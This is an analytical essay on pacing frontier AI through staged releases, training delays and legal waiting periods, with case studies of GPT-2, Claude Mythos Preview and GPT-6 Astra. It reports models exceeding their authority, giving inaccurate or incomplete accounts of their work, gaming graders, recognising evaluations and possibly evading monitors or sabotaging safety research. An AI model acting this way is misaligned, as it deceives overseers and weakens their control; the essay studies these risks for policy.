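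OpenAI reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face as a test. GPT-6 Astra, running without its usual safeguards, never exceeded its authority in the test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. When OpenAI released Astra in early September, it called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. If the two models' test runs were comparable, OpenAI had corrected this behaviour within two months of the incident.

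AISI got a less encouraging result from the same two models. Mint reported that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The new model therefore did better in a reconstruction of a known incident but worse in a related situation that another organisation had designed. OpenAI may have corrected a narrower problem than the tendency to exceed authority, or the model may have recognised the reconstruction. Greater skill at hacking could also explain some of AISI's result.

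OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. But it improved on its predecessor by giving up less readily when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. If she is right, a developer can undo an earlier correction by training the next model for another quality customers want, such as persistence.

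GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was harder to monitor in some tests. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses to do after finding that it had become easier to trick into helping with dangerous requests.

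Thezvi interprets the similar scores as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. After reviewing benchmark results and others' reactions, he judged the model "pretty misaligned". He complained that it pursues whatever an automated grader would reward and expands tasks beyond what the user wanted. At the media company Every, nobody who tried the model switched to it, and staff found it stopped too soon on long programming jobs. Other users praised it, especially for mathematics. On a work benchmark called GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave it an alignment score of 37.6%, about four times the previous best, partly because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

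These findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can ask permission in an insurance task and still pursue the wrong goal in an open-ended one. The behaviour Every complained about could even result from OpenAI making the model less persistent to keep it within bounds, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. The critics report impressions from people who chose to comment, which provide little evidence of how often a fault occurs. OpenAI's tests can measure frequency, but its model increasingly recognises when it is being tested.

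One such pair can refute only a strong version of the third premise. Developers can't count on each model being better aligned than the last, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in important respects than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had praised a few weeks earlier. But the pair is a poor test of whether long study helps. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so its staff had little chance to learn from general use before they trained the new model. If anything, a supporter of pacing would have expected a bad result after so little study.

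GPT-6.2 Astra came after a longer interval, and if it is about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recovered some of what it had lost with 6.1. The recovery was incomplete, because 6.2's habit of leaving out obstacles resembles the inaccurate accounts that helped to stop 6.1. Nobody can say how much studying 6.1 contributed, because OpenAI has no version of 6.2 built without that study to compare. Researchers would learn more by testing several generations on the same new tasks, some of them disguised as ordinary work.

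### Methods that no model has yet been able to defeat

Suppose a monitor stops working once a model's capability passes some threshold. Successes on earlier models show only that the threshold is above the capability of the most capable model tested. The next model might be the first to pass it, and a model that can defeat a monitor may also be able to hide that it has done so. Developers would then still trust the monitor, because of years of good results, after it had stopped working.

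*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer using AI agents for alignment research could fail to align the next agent but believe it had succeeded, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the research. Much of alignment research has no clear standard of success and is hard for people to check, so AI agents could produce convincing results with critical errors that neither they nor the human researchers notice. Thezvi makes a similar criticism of Amodei's plan. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but finds no explanation of why Amodei expects careful operation to be enough for stronger ones, or how Amodei would notice if it were not.

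Researchers can reply that they needn't wait for a hostile model to test a monitor. They can instruct or train a current model to defeat the monitor, and discard the monitor if the model succeeds. This gives them some margin of safety, but a limited one, because the model can't devise tricks beyond its own ability.

Small steps between generations would also help. They don't change T, but they make it likely that the first model to pass T will exceed it only slightly. That model's first attempts at evasion may then be clumsy enough to leave traces. This reply is weaker if abilities arrive in sudden jumps, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports for hacking and mathematics.

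Chen and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well lessons from one generation apply to the next. Researchers would train a forecasting model on what developers knew about one generation, have it predict new or rare faults in the next, and compare the predictions with what happened. The data would come from past generations. A good record over several generations would be much stronger evidence for the third premise than any that exists now. Developers would learn from a bad record how little to rely on old results.

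The objection is strongest against methods that rely on a model's apparent honesty, such as questionnaires and behavioural tests. It is weaker against measures like cutting a network connection or limiting what a password gives access to. A capable model may still find a flaw in them, but engineers can inspect these measures without trusting the model.

### When a month is worth most

If researchers can learn more about the danger from later models, a company might do better to save its delays until dangerous capability is near. A one-month delay postpones that capability by about a month whenever it happens, if nothing else changes, but its timing determines which model researchers can study during the extra month. A later delay gives them a model that more closely resembles the dangerous one, though losing control of that model or having it stolen would also be worse.

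CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is in effect planning to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed and expects the lead to be less than a month by then, so a company that waits until the end to slow down may have no time left for the research.

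The two chief supporters of pacing at the AI companies think the valuable period has already begun. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). By November, he was calling the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Neither man can say where the dangerous level lies, and both work for companies that would benefit if rivals slowed too.

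That uncertainty is a reason not to save all the delay for the end, since a company that doesn't know where the threshold is may pass it before stopping. Engineers can secure training systems with the models they have, and evaluators have to start early because they need months to build long tasks that will be ready when a stronger model arrives. But researchers can't study how a new model deceives people until it exists. Early delay is therefore best used for work that will still be useful after the model changes, while research on the most dangerous behaviour gains more from a later delay. A developer can plan for both delays unless the first uses up its entire lead.

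### Two delays of the same length

Imagine two identical companies, each with 400 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety. Both postpone their next training run by ten weeks. The first company leaves everyone in place. During the delay, its safety staff put in 400 researcher-weeks, and the other 360 researchers put in 3,600 improving the data, training methods and plans for the new model. The run then produces a more capable model than it would have ten weeks earlier.

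The second company moves 160 people from capability research to safety research for the ten weeks. It gets 2,000 researcher-weeks of safety work, five times as much as the first company, and 2,000 of capability work. Both companies could announce the same delay, but the first still spends nine hours on capability research for every hour on safety.

The figures overstate the second company's advantage, because people who change fields need time to become useful and a larger team can't observe ten weeks of real use in two weeks. The first company's delay also has some value, since it gives outside evaluators ten more weeks with the existing models. But a delay does little for premise three if the company uses it to prepare a bigger jump. How a company divides its chips matters too, because safety experiments need computing time. Anthropic has both postponed a training run and moved staff to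 safety work.

### Research run by AI

A company might use AI agents to expand its safety research without moving staff from other work. One of the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results. For a known fault with good tests and 30-minute training runs, AI may already do in days what a small team would do in months. A delay meant only to allow time for such work could be much shorter than it would have been a year ago.

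Observing a model in real work is harder to speed up than running experiments. Suppose a safety programme takes twelve months, eight for designing and running experiments and four for observation. If AI makes the experimental work ten times as fast, the programme still takes 4.8 months. If AI also cuts the time to build the next generation from twelve months to three, the programme finishes 1.8 months after that generation is ready. The developer then needs a delay that it didn't need before, even though its safety research is two and a half times as fast.

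Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Better forecasts of which experiments will succeed would save some of the time spent on these runs.

People also have to check the work. The study's monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and the researchers didn't report any method from the 39 attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, describes how a research model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead staff about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate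 harm, yet weaken the safety measures for later models. If developers use AI to shorten the study of each generation, they will have to spend some of the time they save checking its work.

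## Releasing a model in stages

A staged release lets a developer study a finished model in real use before most people have access to it. The developer can also use the delay to help others prepare, such as by helping software companies repair flaws that the model could exploit. Because a developer may understand its model long before hospitals and banks are ready for it, a delay long enough to study the model may be too short for others to prepare.

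### What a developer decides at each stage

The developer first chooses who gets access, usually starting with its own staff and then adding testers or partner organisations that it can hold to a contract. It can also limit the release by publishing a smaller version of the model, capping the number of users, switching off tools such as web search, or training the model to refuse certain kinds of work. Each limit restricts what the developer can learn. For example, it can't observe how the model uses web search while that tool is switched off.

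During the stage, the developer watches what people ask for and what the model does unprompted. It may also look for misuse elsewhere, such as on forums where criminals trade advice. Then someone has to decide whether to open the next stage. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes staged release as running over a predetermined period. There is no standard length, and she writes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer can instead make the next stage depend on evidence, such as a low rate of successful misuse. It should name that evidence beforehand, because a company with customers waiting will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

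The developer also needs to know what would make it go back a stage. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can cancel accounts or add filters within hours. A government can also force it to restrict access. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to a notice accompanying Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

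### GPT-2 in four sizes

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, immediately, then a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and four research partners learned in those nine months.

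Much of the work studied the model itself. Kreps and McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and asked people whether the results were credible. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real articles. The researchers had hand-picked the three or four most readable of every 20 stories, so they repeated the study without this selection. This time, credibility differed less between the two largest models than between the two middle ones, which suggested that releasing the largest model would add less risk of this kind than the previous release.

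Other results were less reassuring about releasing smaller versions first, which relies on lessons from small models applying to larger ones. OpenAI trained detectors to recognise GPT-2's writing and found that those trained on a large model also worked on smaller ones, but those trained on a small model worked less well on larger ones. In one comparison, a detector trained on the smallest model was 99.3% accurate on that model's text and 79.3% accurate on the largest model's.

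OpenAI also tried to prepare researchers and the public. It published samples of GPT-2's writing in May so that researchers could build detectors, and in November it published the code of its own best detector, which recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. A detector this accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 1% of the posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it will wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written one it catches. OpenAI also hoped that the public would learn to distrust more of what it read, but the report doesn't measure whether this happened.

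OpenAI continued the release partly because it had found no large-scale misuse. It monitored public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the first press coverage and with little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't detect skilled groups such as state agencies, and that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI may also have found no large-scale misuse because GPT-2 was weak, in which case releasing all four sizes in February would have done little harm.

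Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result. Students at Brown University published their replication, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once it had described the method and released a smaller model. It also couldn't reverse any stage of the release, because each stage put another set of weights on the internet.

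### Claude Mythos Preview and the shortage of people to fix things

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

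The model had already found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary network connections. OpenBSD's developers fixed it, but 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at launch, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

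Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and published figures for each step from finding a flaw to fixing it.

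| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that estimate that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that also proved to be of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

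Only the first step was fast. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Patching was further along than the figures suggest, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it and many had received their reports only recently. Researchers customarily give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Even so, more weeks of restricted access would have helped mainly by giving people time to write and install patches.

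In the same weeks, Anthropic learned that the model was right nine times out of ten when it claimed to have found a flaw, but that it overrated severity, since only 62% of the checked flaws were as serious as it had estimated. AISI reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. But engineers searching their own code for bugs can reveal little about how a model would treat a distressed teenager or a fraudster.

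On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually.

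Anthropic made general release conditional on much stronger safeguards against misuse, which it said no company had yet developed. Its May update set no measurable standard for those safeguards and did not tie release to how many flaws maintainers had patched. According to the Tech Trenches commentary, Anthropic was holding Mythos back until June and losing some of its lead by doing so. If general release came then, even a flaw that a partner reported on 7 April would still have been inside the 90-day period, which ran until 6 July. Unpatched flaws matter less if the released model reliably refuses to exploit them, so with a June release the public's safety would have depended on safeguards that did not exist at the start of June.

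### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI spent more of its delay on the model. In early August 2026, it postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra after tests suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had them. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one expert assessment, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a single file.

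During the delay of about four weeks, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own test attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task started by another company's software ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that these monitors cover every external use of Astra with tools and use significant computing power. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which is a problem for a staged release because the developer relies on monitoring to know when to go back a stage.

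OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September to a limited group from Daybreak, its programme for approved security organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers would follow within days. Many users still found this too slow, and Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* states that by the following week the model was available to programmers and in the company's products for work. A week is long enough to catch a server fault or a glaring error but too short for the sort of research Solaiman has in mind, so the useful study of Astra had to come before release or from monitoring afterwards.

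OpenAI kept its restrictions on Astra's strongest hacking functions for longer. At first only a small group of testers could use them, and other approved defenders were to get access later. On 5 November the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, and again limited it to a small number of approved customers because of the harm it could do if misused (Shao 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers in the programme's upper tier over the following weeks.

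Most of the reported work to prepare others therefore came after Astra's general release. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, and sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. They also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, many of which Mozilla had fixed by early November, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

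Mozilla had already done this exercise with Mythos Preview in the spring and had kept strengthening Firefox with several generations of models, yet the next model found 81 more flaws. Defenders who have prepared for one generation will need time to prepare for the next, however well they used the first delay.

### The case for frequent small releases

OpenAI has argued since 2023 for releasing models gradually, which it calls iterative deployment. Few schools, courts or employers change their rules until they have seen the problems for themselves. If developers keep their models secret for a year, everyone has to adjust to a year's progress at once.

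Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the rate that Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, has reported for the period since 2024. A developer that releases one model a year will produce 15-point jumps, while one that releases a model every seven weeks will produce jumps of about 2 points (15 × 7/52). Frequent releases also keep the public closer to the frontier. If both developers release their models as soon as they are ready, the public will never be more than about 2 points behind the seven-week developer, but it will be nearly 15 points behind the yearly developer just before each release. Journalists and regulators would then be debating a model much weaker than the one the yearly developer has internally.

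Attackers also help a developer improve its protections. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February, when it first released a model it treated as highly capable in this field. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. For Astra it improved the model's own refusals and its ability to detect misuse spread over several conversations. A company that had released nothing since February would have had to develop these safeguards without seeing real users try to get around them.

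Defenders benefit from general access too. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for them. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos, a restricted model, and reported to them. The comparison favors Opus 4.7, because the businesses were fixing their own code and their total includes flaws of any severity. Even so, a weaker model that many people can use may sometimes do more for security than a stronger one restricted to a few.

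This is a good argument against long secrecy followed by a sudden general release, but a weaker one for keeping the present speed of development. Smaller steps give a hospital earlier warning but no extra time to replace vulnerable software. If the replacement takes six months, the hospital will face models 7.5 points stronger by the end, whether they arrived in one step or four.

The index also treats every 2-point step as equal. The number of flaws Mozilla found rose tenfold only two months after the release of Opus 4.6, which Mozilla could not have predicted from a smooth average. Small steps also add up, so if a developer releases a model with a 2-point gain every seven weeks and must publish a full study after every 5 points gained since the last one, the third release will require a study, at 21 weeks. Internal use continues under either schedule, so outsiders can still be well behind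 the model that the developer's own staff are using.

People can also learn from a restricted release if the developer publishes what it finds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the evidence of AI's power and risks became undeniable within a few months, and he gives Mythos Preview as the best example. He also saw policymakers become more willing to act. He had an interest in that conclusion, but if he is right, a model with a few dozen users had already prompted some of the adjustment that iterative deployment is meant to produce. Ordinary people would still have had no experience of the model and would have had to trust its developer's account.

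### Few users, and rivals who don't wait

Rare faults take longer to appear when access is restricted. If 200 organisations each run a model 500 times a day, a fault that occurs once in a million runs will appear about once every ten days. After general release, at ten million runs a day, it will appear ten times a day. The first users also tend to be alike. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's flattery because a very broad public was using the model, and a few hundred security engineers would probably have taken much longer to notice it.

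A developer can correct part of this by choosing its first users differently. It could give a new model to a random 1% of ordinary customers and compare their conversations with everyone else's. The random group would have the usual mix of people and tasks. It would also include some criminals, so this method suits a model whose main risk is bad advice better than one that can break into banks' computer systems. A developer worried about both risks could run both kinds of release at the same time, with the dangerous functions switched off for the random group.

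Restricting one model also becomes less effective once another developer releases an equally capable one. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months and thought some might release them without safeguards. Models with published weights may arrive sooner. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found the best of these trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the February model Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests.

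If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model with its hacking skill between August and November 2026. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical security disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. The timing is consistent with attackers using published weights, but the wave does not prove that they were, because defenders also disclose more when they find more flaws. Lambert thought the heavy workload of security teams looked like a sign that the system was working.

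A restricted release therefore gives defenders a head start of uncertain length. Its value depends on what they repair in that time, and maintainers were already short of people in the first six weeks of Glasswing. Paying more maintainers might protect the public better than extending the restriction by another month, though a developer could do both.

### Who gets access first

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, several of which compete with Anthropic in AI. They could use Mythos to search their products for flaws months before smaller rivals could. Anthropic had a good reason to choose them, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs the update, including a small hospital. But the hospital can't use the best model to search the software it wrote for itself, and nobody outside will search that software either.

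Access can differ widely between OpenAI's tiers. In August 2026 OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into Blue, which it recommends for most defenders, and Red, for work such as demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the share of security researchers' requests that each version completed in OpenAI's tests, though TechRadar could not verify the figures.

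| Who had access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol with adapted safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

For this kind of request, approval for the lower tier made almost no difference. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use published models with the protections removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In September, OpenAI accepted that restricting Astra would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. It can't easily avoid this, because a defender trying to prove that a flaw is dangerous may ask for exactly the same program as a criminal preparing to exploit it.

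Developers also decide for themselves who deserves trust. They may favour large customers, their own country or organisations unlikely to criticise them. Solaiman warns that restricting access concentrates power in companies that already have the most data and computers. Publishing the criteria for admission and allowing appeals would reduce the problem. So would giving first access to public bodies and volunteer maintainers, whom Anthropic said it would prioritise as Glasswing grew.

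### Weights that nobody can recall

Staged release works best when the developer keeps the weights and partners only send requests to its computers, because partners can't leak a file they never receive. In 2022, Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on the company's computers before it published the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began. Contracts offer limited protection once partners have the weights. If a developer gives them to 50 partners and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%.

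Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict or withdraw the model. Users can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it and run it where nobody monitors them. The Decoder reported that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Amodei wants governments to be able to have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but they could only block a release of weights, not reverse it. All study of the model, including how people might retrain it for harm, must therefore happen before the final stage, when the weights are published.

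The same property benefits honest users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it even if the company that made it changes its prices or closes down. A developer could preserve much of this benefit by first offering a new model as a service, then publishing the weights some months later if broad use has revealed no serious danger. Most customers would lose little by waiting, but those who can't legally send their data to another company would have to use an older model until then.

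## Waiting periods and delayed training runs

A developer that keeps a new model from the public can still use it to build the next one. Suppose a research team would need twelve months to build a successor with its old tools, but only six with the new model. If the developer withholds the new model for six months but lets the team use it from the first day, the team will finish the successor by the time the new model is released. The delay will have lost the developer some sales without slowing its research.

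Developers already use AI heavily in research, though people still direct the work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the company's plans. METR measured a near-doubling of Anthropic's pace, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) links to help from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers rarely hand high-level planning to agents, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A developer can't yet rely on its current models to build the next generation alone, but it would work considerably more slowly without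 them.

Developers also learn about a model by using it internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Such a trial is a good way to study a model, but it is riskier if the model is also writing its successor's training code, because a fault may affect the next generation before anyone notices it.

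A rule about release dates does not stop a developer from using a new model internally or training the next one. To slow progress, the developer has to restrict that use or delay that training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced both measures.

### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic has pledged that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In it, Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

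Whether the wait applies depends on whether the company thinks a model advances the frontier. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not, so the wait would presumably not have applied to it. Researchers could also have most of a new model's help before the 14 days begin, unless the rule covers checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A late checkpoint may be almost as useful for research as the finished model.

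Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the next generation required better alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. The company wanted above all to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it will judge that progress itself.

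Delaying a training run suits security work better than alignment work, because developers can improve security before there are new weights to steal, but researchers don't yet have the new model to study.

Anthropic has also put general release of new frontier models on hold. According to Freedom Bunker's commentary, the company wants to get better at flagging misuse first. The Straits Times reported that it has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well. The internal delay probably slows capability progress more than the hold on general release, because it limits what Anthropic's own researchers can do.

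Anthropic has also moved staff to safety and security work. By the end of November, dozens of people from technical teams had taken on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An earlier transfer followed incidents in which Claude had acted without authority. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features. Anthropic also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet.

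Whether moving staff to security slows the next model depends on what they worked on before. A product engineer who moves delays a new feature in the Claude app but may not delay the next model. Moving a pretraining researcher takes time away from the next model, which is closer to what Amodei means by slowing down.

### The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait than his company has adopted. Under his proposal, no company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

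He proposes a wait because recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, models would build their successors without anyone intervening or understanding the process, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. A ban on all AI assistance would forbid using AI for routine programming, while a ban on only the extreme case would let a company stop just short of it. A waiting period lets researchers keep using AI but gives people time to study each new model before it helps with AI research.

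Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that he wants researchers to use the time for safety testing and better security.

A 14-day wait is half the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the European code of practice. In 60 to 90 days, outside testers could also write some new tests, run them and repeat those that went wrong. Even the longer wait would only just have covered the time OpenAI took to understand its agents' message board.

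### How much a wait slows development

The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast the developer would otherwise move. Suppose a developer needs c days to build each generation and can't start without the newest model, and a rule adds a wait of w days. Each generation then takes c + w days instead of c, so the developer moves at c/(c + w) of its former speed. With a 14-day wait, a developer that needs 180 days per generation keeps 180/194 of its speed, or 93%, while one that needs 10 days keeps 10/24, or 42%.

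| Time to build one generation | Speed left with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 days | 42% | 14% | 10% |

The wait also limits the number of generations per year, however fast AI could build them. A 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 (365/14), a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

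The rule therefore matters most when development is fast. Suppose the next generation takes 180 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, the first six generations take about 354 days and the next six take less than six days. With a 14-day wait, the first six take about 438 days, only 24% longer, but the next six take about 90 days, or 16 times as long. The later generations in this example are unrealistically fast, since training takes time even when research takes none. But the example shows why Amodei can describe such a short wait as protection against a runaway process while expecting it to be a small burden today.

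In practice, a waiting period usually slows developers less than the formula predicts. A careful developer would test a new model before using it for research, and if that testing would have taken ten days anyway, a 14-day rule adds only four. Developers also work on several models at once, so a team that is already training the next model may lose little time while it waits to use the latest one.

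The older model can also continue the research during the wait. If it works at a fraction f of the new model's speed, a wait of w days delays the developer by only (1 − f) × w days. For example, if the older model works at 80% of the new one's speed, a 90-day wait delays the developer by 18 days. A developer that needs 180 days per generation then keeps 91% of its speed, instead of the 67% it would keep if research stopped during the wait.

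The ceiling can also disappear if the older model is fast enough. At 80% of the new model's speed, it could finish a 60-day generation in 75 days, before a 90-day wait ended. The developer couldn't keep up this speed indefinitely, because the newest model it was allowed to use would fall increasingly far behind the newest one it had built. Still, a rule that restricts only the new model guarantees that the developer's research tools are at least w days old, which is weaker than guaranteeing a w-day pause in research.

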